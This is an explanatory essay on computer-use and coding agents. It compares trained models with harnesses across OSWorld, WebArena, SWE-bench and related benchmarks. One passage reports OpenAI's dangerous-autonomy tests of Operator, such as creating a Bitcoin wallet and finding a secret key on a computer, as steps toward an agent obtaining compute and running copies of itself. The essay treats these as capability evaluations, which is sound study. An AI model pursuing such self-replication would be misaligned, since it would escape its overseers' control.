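Practice with a calculator can't teach a model to fill in a supplier's order form, so Claude must already have known most of what it needed, and the training connected that knowledge to the screen. Anthropic similarly described computer use in its risk assessment as mainly "lowering the barrier to AI systems applying their existing cognitive skills". This supports the view that training mostly draws out skills a model already has. But aiming a cursor was a new skill, and Claude couldn't have used its existing skills without it. Anthropic didn't say how much of the training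 was imitation and how much was reinforcement learning.

Claude scored 14.9% on OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks. The next best model that worked from screenshots scored 7.7%, and people score 70–75%. Claude was still unreliable. While Anthropic was filming demonstrations, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another session it left a coding task to look at photos of Yellowstone National Park.

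### How Operator's model works

In January 2025 OpenAI released Operator, an agent with its own web browser. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), its model, CUA, combines GPT-4o's vision with reasoning learned through reinforcement learning.

CUA runs in the usual agent loop, with screenshots as its input and a virtual mouse and keyboard as its tools. If a user asks for a Spotify playlist of popular American songs from the 1990s, CUA reasons in text about the current and earlier screenshots, then requests a click, a scroll or typing. It stops when it needs the user to do something, such as enter a password.

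OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) describes two parts of CUA's training. Supervised learning taught the model to read a screen and click accurately, using data that included demonstrations by human trainers. Reinforcement learning then taught it to reason, correct errors and adapt to unexpected events. Only the reinforcement learning could count as agent training, and OpenAI's launch results don't include a score for the model before that stage. We therefore can't tell how much of CUA's success came from learning to carry out whole tasks and how much from learning to click accurately.

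OpenAI also published results for a few tasks that it ran ten times each. CUA made the Spotify playlist in all ten attempts, and entered a seven-item shopping list into the to-do app Todoist in all ten as well. It found a suitable townhouse on the property site Redfin in only three attempts, and formatted a short text in an unfamiliar online HTML editor in four. OpenAI explained that CUA struggles with interfaces that were rare in its training and tends to resort to trial and error.

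Prompting strongly affected some of these results. In three of ten attempts, CUA found a London concert hall that met a list of requirements. It succeeded in eight of ten when the prompt stated the hours more exactly and included a hint to check the site's filters. The sample is small, but the hint probably helped, and a harness could have supplied it. The failures also look more like unreliability than inability, since CUA completed even the HTML task several times.

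### Where plain GPT-4o did better

OpenAI tested Operator for dangerous kinds of autonomy, such as obtaining computing power and running a copy of a language model. Operator did worse than GPT-4o, the chat model OpenAI built it from, on several of the component tasks. GPT-4o created a Bitcoin wallet in 86% of attempts and Operator in 10%. GPT-4o found a secret key among the files on a computer in 32% of attempts, while Operator never did.

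GPT-4o presumably worked with text commands, whereas Operator had to look at screenshots of a terminal. OpenAI found that Operator almost always read long codes off the screen instead of copying and pasting them, and that it often misread them. In one test, it reached the right web page in all ten attempts but never correctly transcribed the first 60 letters of the Ebola genome. It also made mistakes in text editors and then used up its time trying to fix them.

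Better instructions could make up for some of this. Operator failed every time it tried to load a packaged program and launch a server from it, until OpenAI gave it more detailed prompts. Then it succeeded in 90% of attempts. Ten attempts with the original prompt would have suggested that the model couldn't do the task. The same detailed prompts didn't help it find the secret key, though. Operator's training had prepared it for websites, so a chat model with a suitable text interface could be the better agent for work in a terminal.

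### The rivals in OpenAI's launch table

OpenAI tested CUA on OSWorld and two web benchmarks, WebArena and WebVoyager. WebArena uses offline imitations of sites such as shops and forums, while WebVoyager uses live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps. For the web benchmarks, OpenAI listed separate previous best scores for systems that used only the screen, mouse and keyboard and for agents built specifically for the web.

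| Benchmark | CUA | Best earlier screen-only system | Best earlier web agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 38.1% | 22.0% | – | 72.4% |
| WebArena | 58.1% | 36.2% | 57.1% | 78.2% |
| WebVoyager | 87.0% | 56.0% | 87.0% | – |

CUA scored far higher than earlier systems with the same interface. OpenAI's chart plots Claude's results at several step limits, so the 22.0% OSWorld score that CUA was compared with is probably from Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a larger limit than in Anthropic's first test. If so, both systems in that comparison were trained models.

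CUA had almost no lead over the web agents. One percentage point on WebArena is about eight of its 812 tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. OpenAI didn't name these agents, but they are fairly easy to identify from their scores.

The 57.1% matches the 57.14% in Zeta Labs' *AWA 1.5 Achieves Breakthrough Performance on WebArena Benchmark* (2024). Zeta Labs was a start-up whose web agent, Jace, owed its abilities to AWA-1, the start-up's own language model for interacting with websites, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). AWA 1.5 was therefore probably a trained agent too, but it is unclear whether Zeta Labs used reinforcement learning or only imitation.

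Zeta Labs (2024) had also tested Jace with different models on common web tasks, such as ordering a pizza. Jace completed 89% of them with the company's own model, AWA-1, and 68% with GPT-4o, while an open-source web agent running on GPT-4o completed 25%. These results suggest that Jace's harness raised the completion rate by 43 points over the open-source one, and that AWA-1 added another 21. But this was a start-up's internal test of its own product, and AWA-1 may have had a different base model from GPT-4o.

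On WebVoyager, the rival that scored 87% was almost certainly Kura, an agent from another start-up. Kura beat Claude's computer-use demo by 31 points, which would put Claude at the 56% in OpenAI's table. Kura AI describes a planner, an executor and a critic that debate each action, using both the image of a page and its underlying structure. It is unclear whether the company trained any of them.

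A chat model did just as well on this benchmark. In *Browser Use = state of the art Web Agent*, Zunic reported 89.1% for Browser Use, an open-source harness running on GPT-4o. The three agents faced slightly different sets of tasks. Browser Use's figure covers 586 tasks, and Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* leaderboard shows that Kura left out 41 of the benchmark's 643. OpenAI reported in *CUA eval extra information* (2025) that it removed 35 broken tasks. If OpenAI started from the same 643, CUA, Kura and Browser Use completed nearly the same number of tasks: about 529, 524 and 522 respectively.

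The choice of grader can change a score by more than those differences. Notte, another agent on the leaderboard, reported 86.2% but scored 79.0% with a language-model grader. OpenAI described most WebVoyager tasks as relatively simple, which may be why a trained model had little room to stand out.

CUA also had more help on WebArena than you would expect for an agent described as universal. OpenAI added tips for each website to its prompts, explaining, for example, where to find sales reports in the shop's admin pages and that "subreddit" meant a forum. On OSWorld, OpenAI moved the desktop's dock from the left of the screen to the right because this slightly improved the results. A model that works from pixels can be sensitive to a change that a human user might barely notice.

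### The o3 version and ChatGPT agent

In May 2025 OpenAI replaced the model behind Operator with one based on o3. OpenAI (2025) describes the new model as a variant of o3 with "minimal additional training", including data on when to refuse a request or ask for confirmation. The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator Agent gets o3 upgrade for more precise browser control* reports that OpenAI had also trained it specifically to operate computer interfaces. It is unclear how much of the model's ability comes from this training rather than from o3.

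VentureBeat lists the new model at 62.9% on WebArena, compared with 48.1% for the old one. The old model had scored 58.1% on WebArena at launch. Leaving out the website tips could explain the ten-point drop, but so could other changes to the test. On GAIA, the test of everyday research questions, the new model scored 62.2%, up from the old model's 12.3%. A stronger reasoning model probably accounts for much of that gain, because GAIA requires combining facts as well as navigating an interface.

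Two months later, OpenAI combined its agents into ChatGPT agent. The *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a new model in the o3 family with Deep Research's ability to investigate, Operator's visual browser and a terminal with limited network access. Operator had been clumsy with text and code, and o3 Operator had no terminal. ChatGPT agent could use commands to work with text and code, and the mouse for websites. OpenAI announced in an update to *Introducing Operator* (2025) that the separate Operator site would close within weeks.

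The combined agent did, however, score lower than o3 with browsing on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions (91.4% versus 95.4%). OpenAI said part of the gap came from faulty answer keys that the agent's more thorough research had exposed.

### OSWorld-Verified

Early OSWorld scores were hard to compare because each developer ran the tests on its own machines, and some changed the tasks. Websites had also added checks that blocked automated visitors, and some instructions were ambiguous, such as a request for a "purple" background with no shade specified. In July 2025 XLANG Lab, which made the benchmark, released a repaired version. Its *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) says about ten people spent roughly two months fixing some 300 reported problems. The lab also began running other developers' agents itself.

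Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026) reproduces the official results. The table shows some of those from July and August 2025, at different step limits. Most come from single runs. With 369 tasks, chance alone gives each score a standard error of about two and a half points.

| System | 15 steps | 50 steps | 100 steps | Can run code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 9.1% | 17.2% | 23.0% | no |
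| CUA alone | 26.0% | 31.3% | 30.5% | no |
| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 31.2% | 43.9% | 41.4% | no |
| GPT-4o with Jedi-7B | 26.8% | 27.0% | 29.3% | no |
| o3 with Jedi-7B | 42.4% | 50.6% | 51.0% | no |
| o3 in GTA1 | – | 48.6% | 53.1% | yes |
| o3 in Agent S2.5 | 39.0% | 54.2% | 56.0% | no |
| CoACT-1 | 39.8% | 56.4% | 59.9% | yes |

CUA beat o3 in a plain loop at every step limit. Its advantage was greatest at 15 steps, where it solved almost three times as many tasks, and much smaller at 100. Training seems to have taught CUA to work efficiently, while o3 needed many more steps to reach a lower score. But three elaborate harnesses raised o3's score to between 51% and 56%, well above CUA and Claude Sonnet 4. XLANG Lab concluded that such harnesses can greatly improve the performance of a reasoning model that wasn't trained specifically for computer use.

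However, none of those three was a thin wrapper, because each paired o3 with a separate grounding model. Grounding means finding the exact place on the screen that a description refers to. Jedi-7B is a seven-billion-parameter model trained for this task. If o3's next action is to click "the Save button in the dialog box", Jedi-7B computes the coordinates. GTA1 has its own trained grounding model and can also run code. Agent S2.5 uses o3 for planning and a specialist model for grounding. It comes from Simular, whose earlier paper on Agent S2 described a "compositional generalist-specialist framework".

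CoACT-1 scored highest, at 60.8% with a limit of 150 steps. It can run code, so it can change 200 cells in a spreadsheet with a short script instead of clicking on each one. This avoids the visual text editing at which Operator did poorly.

The two Jedi results allow a more controlled comparison. Adding Jedi raised GPT-4o from about 5%, XLANG Lab's figure for the model alone, to 29.3%, a gain of about 24 points. It raised o3 from 23.0% to 51.0%, a gain of 28 points. Apparently, both models could plan many tasks that they failed on their own because they couldn't reliably hit the right spot on the screen. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 as the planner mattered almost as much, adding about 18 points without Jedi and 22 with it.

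OpenAI also built CUA on GPT-4o, so comparing it with GPT-4o plus Jedi shows two ways of improving the same chat model. CUA scored about 31% and GPT-4o with Jedi scored 29.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On these tasks, adding a small model to aim the mouse helped GPT-4o about as much as OpenAI's training did. However, OpenAI reported 38.1% for CUA on the original benchmark, with its own prompts and up to 200 steps, so XLANG Lab's set-up may have understated what CUA could do. The two systems may also have used different versions of GPT-4o.

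This result is evidence against the claim that only training a model on whole tasks can make it a good computer-use agent. The harness still relied on a trained component, Jedi, but Jedi was small and separate from the planner, and the same copy worked with both GPT-4o and o3.

Reinforcement learning also contributes less to many of the "specialized" models on the leaderboard than that label suggests. XLANG Lab examined UI-TARS and OpenCUA, at the time the most successful models with published technical details, and attributed their success mainly to large collections of recordings of people using computers. These recordings may teach models things about menus and buttons that they don't learn in pretraining.

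### General models overtake the wrappers

The wrappers' lead over models running alone didn't last. By the end of October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 62.9% without code or a separate grounding model, slightly more than CoACT-1's best result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 72.1% in March 2026. Sonnet's score with the same 100-step limit had risen by about 31 points in eight months. These were general models, but Anthropic had been training Claude for computer use since 2024. Their success is evidence for training the main model to use computers, though better pretraining may explain part of the improvement.

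Developers then built new wrappers around the better models. The company Pointer put Sonnet 4.6 into a framework that can run code, which raised the score from 72.1% to 81.5% and prevented about a third of the model's remaining failures. Switching to the newer Claude Opus 4.7 added only another 2.1 points.

Claude Fable 5 soon passed that result too, scoring 86.0% on its own in August 2026, close to the 85.0% that R&D World (2026) lists from Anthropic's own tests. A framework from the company Intelligence Indeed had the highest score on the leaderboard at that point, 90.2%. It led Fable 5 by about 15 tasks, based on one run of each. Part of that lead may come from the framework's ability to run code, which Fable 5 couldn't do in its test, or from the framework's underlying model, which isn't named on the leaderboard.

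The lead has changed hands quickly. According to the leaderboard's dates, a model running alone passed CoACT-1 after about three months and Pointer's best result after a little over two months. Agent S3, Simular's successor to Agent S2.5, stayed ahead longer, scoring 69.9% in October 2025 before Sonnet 4.6 beat it five months later. A company that sells a wrapper can switch to a better model when one appears, so it doesn't necessarily fall behind, but it can't expect a lead that depends on one model to last long.

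With GPT-5, Agent S3 averaged 62.6% over ten runs, and it scored 69.9% when it made ten attempts at each task and chose the one it judged best. An imperfect choice among related attempts therefore prevented about a fifth of the failures, using roughly ten times the computation. This works on a virtual desktop because the harness can start each attempt from a fresh copy of the machine, which it can't do with a real order or payment.

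The same model still scores much higher in a good harness than in a bad one. With a limit of 50 steps, GPT-5 scored 53.6% in a framework from the automation company UiPath and 65.8% in OS-Symphony, from Shanghai AI Laboratory. Unlike UiPath's framework, OS-Symphony could run code. UiPath gained almost as much by replacing GPT-5 with Claude Opus 4.5, which raised its score to 64.4%.

Specialised training can still make a fairly small model competitive. H Company's Holo3 has 35 billion parameters and uses only a fraction of them for each token. It averaged 80.4% over two runs in April 2026, more than Sonnet 4.6 had scored the month before. CUA had been far behind the best wrappers nine months earlier, so training for a single kind of work had evidently improved too. Such a model could be a sensible alternative to a much larger general one for a company that needs an agent only to click through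 software.

By this stage, OSWorld-Verified had become too easy to distinguish the best agents well. People score about 72% on it, and the typical task takes a person around two minutes. High scores on such short tasks are weak evidence of how long an agent could work unsupervised.

### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab and its collaborators designed *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) to test longer work. Its 108 tasks take people a median of about 1.6 hours each. Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 on the original benchmark.

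In one task, the agent has to submit an expense claim. It must follow a tutorial, find the right amount among messy receipts, trace the order through an email account and a bank account, and recover an employee's details from an earlier report. A new email arrives while it is working and changes what it should do. Later it finds an inconsistency that only the user can resolve, so a simulated user is available to answer questions.

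The evaluators check the final state of the computer against an average of about 27 checkpoints per task. An agent completes a task only if it passes every checkpoint, but it also receives a partial score for those it passes. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses full completion in its chart. The difference between the two measures can matter a lot to a user, because an expense claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount might pass most checkpoints and still be useless.

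Claude Opus 4.8 had the best result in the paper, completing 20.6% of the tasks with maximum reasoning and up to 500 steps, although it had scored about 83% on OSWorld-Verified. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13%, with less than a fifth as many tokens as Opus. Opus's partial score was 54.8%, so it earned an average of about 43% of the available credit on the tasks it didn't complete. On the longest tasks, full completion fell almost to zero while partial scores stayed high.

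This pattern partly fits the argument that small errors ruin long tasks, but the errors weren't independent. With an independent 54.8% chance of passing each of 27 checkpoints, Opus would have completed about one task in eleven million. It actually completed one in five, so its successes were clustered. It got nearly everything right on some tasks, while on others an early misunderstanding probably spoiled many later steps.

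Agents now had more trouble managing a task than clicking. According to *OSWorld 2.0*, they carried out individual actions well but forgot constraints, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and submitted work without checking it. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own mistakes. Jedi can help a model locate what it has decided to click, but not remember a spending limit it read two hundred steps earlier.

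A harness might still help with some of these failures, such as by keeping a list of the user's constraints in every prompt or making the agent read new messages before submitting a form. The model would still have to judge which old record mattered and whether an inconsistency was serious enough to raise with the user. The paper recommends better memory and self-correction rather than just larger models or longer runs. Developers could improve both through training or the harness, but the published scores don't show which works better on tasks of this length.

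Newer models do better. In September 2026, OpenAI reported partial scores of 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra, 70.2% for Claude Opus 5 and 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the tasks that work without internet access. These scores therefore shouldn't be compared with the 20.6%, and they are only approximately comparable with Opus 4.8's 54.8%. OpenAI estimated that Astra takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with about 75 for Sol.

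OpenAI says that Astra is also better at keeping track of earlier requirements when a user changes the instructions, and at asking questions when the answer could affect the outcome. The OSWorld 2.0 team had found both weaknesses, among others, in earlier models. Astra's partial score still falls more than a quarter short of full checkpoint credit, and missing a single checkpoint leaves a task incomplete.

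## The same model in different harnesses

A direct way to measure a harness's effect is to run the same tasks in different harnesses while keeping the model's weights fixed. Researchers did this many times in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. In some tests the choice of harness made almost no difference, while in others it mattered more than the choice of model.

### Commercial harnesses and simple loops

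METR measures most time horizons in its own harnesses, so some readers distrust the figures. Anthropic and OpenAI have put a lot of work into Claude Code and Codex, so one might expect models to do much better in those harnesses. In February 2026 METR tested this with two models. It ran Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, which is little more than the basic agent loop. It ran GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, a METR harness in which one copy of the model suggests a strategy, several propose actions and others rate the proposals.

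METR then bootstrapped its results, resampling them many times and counting how often each harness gave the longer time horizon. Claude Code did so in 50.7% of the samples, practically a tie. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may be the better harness for GPT-5, but the difference isn't statistically significant. Quadrupling Claude Code's token budget barely changed its result.

In Codex, GPT-5 also ended many runs with a short report to a user who wasn't there, with offers like "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git." METR took this as a sign that the model hadn't recognised that the test was fully automated, and suspected that the lack of dialogue made the situation unfamiliar. People mostly use Codex and Claude Code interactively, which may be why neither had an advantage when the agent had to finish a job alone.

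*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger comparison, of eight models on 6,627 tasks from 54 benchmarks. Each model ran each task three times in Terminus-2, a harness that accepts any model, and three times in its maker's own harness (Codex, Claude Code or Gemini CLI). After adjusting for the difficulty of each benchmark, the estimated effects of the models spanned 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 5.2 times the range for the harnesses (0.087).

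That ratio depends on the models tested, which included small ones like GPT-5-nano as well as Claude Opus 4.6. The 0.087 is nearly nine points, about the same as the largest gain Du and colleagues got from training a model inside its harness. Terminus-2 takes the agent through planning, execution and completion in a fixed order, with no built-in loop for checking and correcting the work. GPT-5.4 gave up on hard tasks more often in Terminus-2 than in Codex.

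The harness mattered least in *InfoOrgBench* (Ou, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which tested nine models in five harnesses. The agent sorts a few dozen scattered records, such as notes from several meetings, into folders that match their original structure. The models' average scores were up to 27.2 points apart, but no harness raised or lowered the average by more than 0.7 points. For seven of the nine models, the best and worst harnesses were at most 2.3 points apart. When the researchers ran one combination of model and harness three times, its average varied by up to 0.4 points and its score on a single task changed by 5.9 points on average. A difference of about a point between two harnesses could therefore easily be due to chance.

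A harness can also change how many tokens a model uses to solve a task. According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved coding task in a harness called Pi and 2.6 million in mini-swe-agent, with little difference in accuracy.

### How the choice of models affects the answer

*DeltaScience* (2026) reports a much larger effect on its 65 research problems, which include reconstructing the edge of the plasma in a fusion reactor from magnetic measurements. The model HY4 scored 27.3 out of 100 in the CodeBuddy harness and 38.3 in the DSH harness, a gain of 11.0 points (95% confidence interval 6.7 to 15.4). Swapping models within a harness changed the score by only 5 to 6 points.

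The harness change also raised the number of tasks that HY4 passed at least once in five attempts from 19 (29.2%) to 29 (44.6%). The weights hadn't changed, so HY4 must have had abilities that it didn't show in CodeBuddy. If training had produced the same result, it would count as some evidence of a capability gain.

However, HY4 was the only model that ran in two harnesses, and it may have been a bad match for CodeBuddy. The model swaps were also between fairly similar models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Across the whole benchmark, scores ranged from 19.8 to 61.3.

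Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* that harnesses often matter more than models when the models are close in ability. On SWE-bench Pro, for example, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% in a standard harness and 55.4% in Claude Code, a difference of 9.5 points. The six leading models were within 4.9 points of each other in the standard harness.

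Published scores like these come from teams with different engineering budgets, so Zhang and colleagues also ran an experiment on 100 problems from SWE-bench Verified. The minimal harness had no compaction, retries or checks, so it was close to a thin wrapper. The improved harness shortened the context, simplified the tool descriptions and retried failed tool calls. The full harness also made the model check its work, detected repeated actions and could return to an earlier state. Each score is the average of two runs.

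| Model | Minimal harness | Improved harness | Full harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5% | 56.5% | 65.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 63.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0% | 59.0% | 60.5% |

Going from the minimal to the full harness added 8.5 to 13.0 points, while the models within any one harness were 2.5 to 5.0 points apart. But Zhang and colleagues had picked three models that ranked close together on a coding leaderboard and designed the harnesses to be different, so the comparison between the two effects is weak evidence about models in general. The gains are more informative, because they show how much of a strong, recent model's ability a thin wrapper can leave unused. Some of the gain may come from extra computation, since the full harness checks every step.

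The dependence on which models and harnesses a researcher picks can be written down exactly. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, split the score of model m in harness h into five parts:

score = μ + αₘ + βₕ + γₘₕ + ε

- μ is the average over all models and harnesses.
- αₘ is how far model m is above or below that average across all harnesses.
- βₕ is the same for harness h across all models.
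- γₘₕ is the extra score, positive or negative, from how well this model and this harness suit each other.
- ε is the variation between repeated runs.

If every model runs in every harness, the average variance across harnesses exceeds the average variance across models only when the harness effects (β) vary more than the model effects (α). Similar models have similar α values, so testing only similar models makes the harness look more important, while including a very weak model makes it look less important. A ratio like the 5.2 in Harbor therefore can't be carried over to another set of models.

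Wang, Zhao and Ding applied this to five open models in five harnesses, with 107 medical tasks and three runs of each. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variance, the harness for 12%, the match between them (γ) for another 12%, and chance for 18%. The third view, that model and harness form one system, is mainly a claim about γ, which in this test mattered as much as the harness but much less than the model.

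### Missing answers and mismatched tools

Many of the largest gaps come from agents that never deliver an answer. In the medical study, the share of runs that ended with an answer differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses on clinical calculations and questions about long patient histories. On the questions that every harness answered, scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points. With one model, the harness ZeroClaw reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations.

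Timeouts matter less in *DeltaScience*, where the median limit was eight hours. In CodeBuddy, 14.9% of HY4's runs ended in timeouts or errors, compared with 6.2% in DSH. Excluding the runs that timed out reduces the gap between the two harnesses from 11.0 points to 8.6, so most of the gap has another cause.

A mismatch between a model's habits and its tools can greatly lower its score. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven harnesses on 274 general work tasks, once per combination. Nine of the models scored 5.0 to 9.5 points higher in their best harness than in their worst. The tenth, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, a gap of 39.2 points.

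Goose has a shell but no separate tool for reading text files. In the runs that Yao and colleagues inspected, Qwen tried 69 times to call tools that didn't exist, and 68 of those calls were to `read` or `read_file`. Other models used the shell instead. Qwen sometimes accessed the files eventually but still never wrote the documents the task required. An engineer could fix the failed calls by adding a tool with the expected name, but that probably wouldn't get Qwen to write the documents.

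The Nanobot harness had a different fault. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its compaction replaced tool results with a notice before the model had seen them. Nanobot was the worst harness for all three GPT-5.6 models, and excluding it shrinks the gap between each model's best and worst harness from 5.0–6.6 points to about 3. Much of the spread in such studies therefore comes from faulty harnesses, so a developer who already has a decent one should expect a smaller gain from switching than the full spread suggests.

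Models also show no consistent advantage in their own maker's harness. All three GPT-5.6 models scored slightly higher in Claude Code than in Codex on the general tasks, but Codex was the best harness for two of them on 26 tasks with images and other media. In *InfoOrgBench*, GPT-6.1 Sol got its lowest score in Codex. These results are hard to reconcile with a strict version of the third view, although they don't show how much of each model's training took place in Codex.

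### How much the task leaves to the harness

An agent sorting fifty short notes needs little from its harness beyond a way to read and move files, but longer tasks give the harness more to do. Wang, Zhao and Ding built a test harness with components they could switch off, and limited each request to about 65,000 tokens. When they switched off the component that summarizes older history, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B ran out of context in 67 of 72 attempts at browser tasks, and its success rate fell from 44% to about 5%. Removing the summaries made no difference on the much shorter calculation tasks. At the models' normal context limits, the commercial and open-source harnesses needed summaries in only 2–5% of runs.

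The same component can also help one model and not another. Removing the planning tool made gpt-oss-120b stop much earlier, which cut its success rate on the browser tasks from 18% to zero, but Qwen's success rate didn't change.

A model may get the same average score in two harnesses but solve different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of 39 tasks (82.1%) in each of two harnesses, but the outcomes differed on 12 tasks. Only one of the seven tasks it failed in each harness was the same. Someone who ran both and could recognise the correct result would have solved 38 of the 39. Some of these differences are probably due to chance, since a second run in the same harness might also have failed on different tasks.

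### Whether stronger models depend less on the harness

A capable model might work out the procedures that a harness would otherwise supply. Yao and colleagues found some support for this, as models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B). The two weakest models in *InfoOrgBench* also had the largest gaps. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026), a study of banking rules, found that the harness significantly affected DeepSeek-V4-Flash but had no detectable effect on the newer V4.1-Flash. However, the evidence that harness effects differed between models was only suggestive.

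*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) found a different pattern on everyday research questions. The study's preregistered prediction was that more capable models would depend less on the harness, but on the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 gained more from an elaborate harness than the smaller Claude models did, and its accuracy differed by as much as 28 points between harnesses. A harness with several cooperating agents beat a simple loop for the Claude models but not for Gemini 3.1 Pro or GPT-5.5, so the model's family seemed to matter more than its capability.

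In experiments from October 2026, Rodionov compared a general agent to a harness built for the games in ARC-AGI-3. The specialised harness sorts observations by level and attempt, requires the model to keep a written account of how the game works, and controls restarts, but it doesn't supply extra rules or solutions. The last column of the table below shows the fraction of the gap between the general agent's score and 100% that the specialised harness closed.

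| Model and reasoning effort | General agent | Specialised harness | Gain (points) | Shortfall removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 26 | 35% |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 21 | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21 | 73% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8 | 79% |

The specialised harness added the fewest points in the strongest set-up, but that set-up had only about ten points left to gain, and the harness gained nearly four-fifths of them. Someone who cares about the remaining failures could reasonably conclude that the harness was more useful there than in weaker set-ups. The harness also used about 1.7 times as many cost-weighted tokens as the general agent in the strongest set-up and almost seven times as many in the weakest, so extra computation may explain part of the gain.

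The general agent was already instructed to restart a game only after losing it. Rodionov had a script restart the game at that point instead of leaving the decision to the model. This closed between about a third and three-fifths of the remaining gap between an improved version of the general agent and the specialised harness. The model didn't always use the rule well when the decision was its own, which fits the view that agents often need more reliability rather than new knowledge.

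### What a harness can add to a chat model

Nearly all the models in these comparisons had agent training, so the results show what a harness adds to a trained agent but provide little evidence of what it could add to a chat model. A chat model might gain more, because it has more weaknesses for a harness to correct, or less, if it can't make good use of the harness's tools and feedback.

Older results suggest that the gains can be large. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, lists GPT-4o as solving 23.2% of SWE-bench problems in SWE-agent and 38.8% in Agentless. SWE-agent lets the model choose each action, while Agentless fixes the main steps in advance. The model locates the faulty code and drafts several patches, and the program selects one. GPT-4o did better when it had fewer decisions to make, which fits Tobin's claim that chat models are bad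 at making decisions during long tasks. The result also shows that a programmer can work around some of that weakness without training the model, at least when the steps are predictable.

The survey lists Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 at between 73.2% and 77.6%, depending on the harness. Even in its better harness, GPT-4o solved only about half as many problems. The Claude models are newer and have stronger base models, so agent training can't explain all of that gap. The scores also come from different teams, and Agentless used extra computation to draft several patches.

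Other large gains for models without much agent training also came from harnesses that did more than run a loop. Adding Jedi, itself a trained model, raised GPT-4o's score on OSWorld by about 24 points. In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), a strong model wrote harnesses for a weaker one, and the best harness raised the weaker model's score from 0.489 to 0.912 on tasks that test reasoning about what other people think. Stronger target models had less room to improve. These harnesses contain task-specific logic or trained parts, so they don't show that a thin wrapper can turn a chat model into a good agent.

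*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) estimated how much extra training compute would give the same improvement as various additions to a finished model. According to Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, the estimate for an agent harness called LATS was about ten times the original training compute. This suggests that adding a harness is much cheaper than getting a similar improvement through training, although more training compute might not improve a model in the same ways.

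In an early experiment, METR (2024) tested agents based on versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 on a mixed set of fairly easy tasks. OpenAI's post-training raised GPT-4's success rate by 26 percentage points, about as much as moving from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR's own changes to the prompts and tools added less, and their effect wasn't statistically significant. This is some of the best evidence from the chat-model period that changing the weights can improve an agent more than changing the harness. But OpenAI's post-training wasn't limited to agent training, and METR made only a modest effort to improve the agents, so a better harness might have added more.

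## The same harness before and after training

Researchers can also keep the harness fixed and change the weights. They test a model, give it agent training, and test it again with the same tools and prompts. If the score rises by more than chance would explain, the training caused the rise. Several teams ran this experiment in 2026, mostly with coding agents, and nearly all saw higher scores. It is much harder to tell whether the trained agents could do anything new.

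### Kimi K2.7 Code before and after training

Mehta and colleagues report some of the largest gains. They work at Surge AI, which sells training tasks like the 1,700 it used on Kimi K2.7 Code, so they had a commercial interest in a good result. They trained a small set of added weights, with no imitation stage beforehand, and left the model's trillion original parameters unchanged. They then ran the model once on each of six outside benchmarks. The p-value in the table is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the training had no effect.

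| Benchmark | Harness | Before | After | Tasks solved | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | mini-swe-agent | 60.1% | 64.8% | 439, then 474 of 731 | 0.059 |
| DeepSWE | mini-swe-agent | 31.0% | 43.4% | 35, then 49 of 113 | 0.055 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Terminus-2 | 67.4% | 82.0% | 60, then 73 of 89 | 0.028 |
| Terminal-Bench 3 | mini-swe-agent | 1.4% | 12.1% | 1 of 74, then 8 of 66 | 0.010 |
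| Terminal-Bench 4 | mini-swe-agent | 0.0% | 7.6% | 0, then 5 of 66 | 0.029 |
| SWE-Marathon | Claude Code | 5.0% | 25.0% | 1, then 5 of 20 | 0.089 |

Several of these gains wouldn't be convincing alone, but together they are. The pooled gain across the five independent sets of tasks is 7.0 points (p < 0.001), counting Terminal-Bench 3 and its revision, Terminal-Bench 4, as one set. Three of the five sets came out after Surge AI had collected its training tasks, so nobody could have written the training tasks to resemble them. The gain on those three is also significant (p = 0.004).

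The "before" scores for DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench 2.1 come from public leaderboards. When Mehta and colleagues ran the untrained model on DeepSWE themselves, in the same harness, it scored 26.5% instead of 31.0%, so the true gain on DeepSWE could be 17 points instead of 12. A difference in set-up of this kind could also account for part of the gain on Terminal-Bench 2.1, but they have no run of their own on that benchmark to check this.

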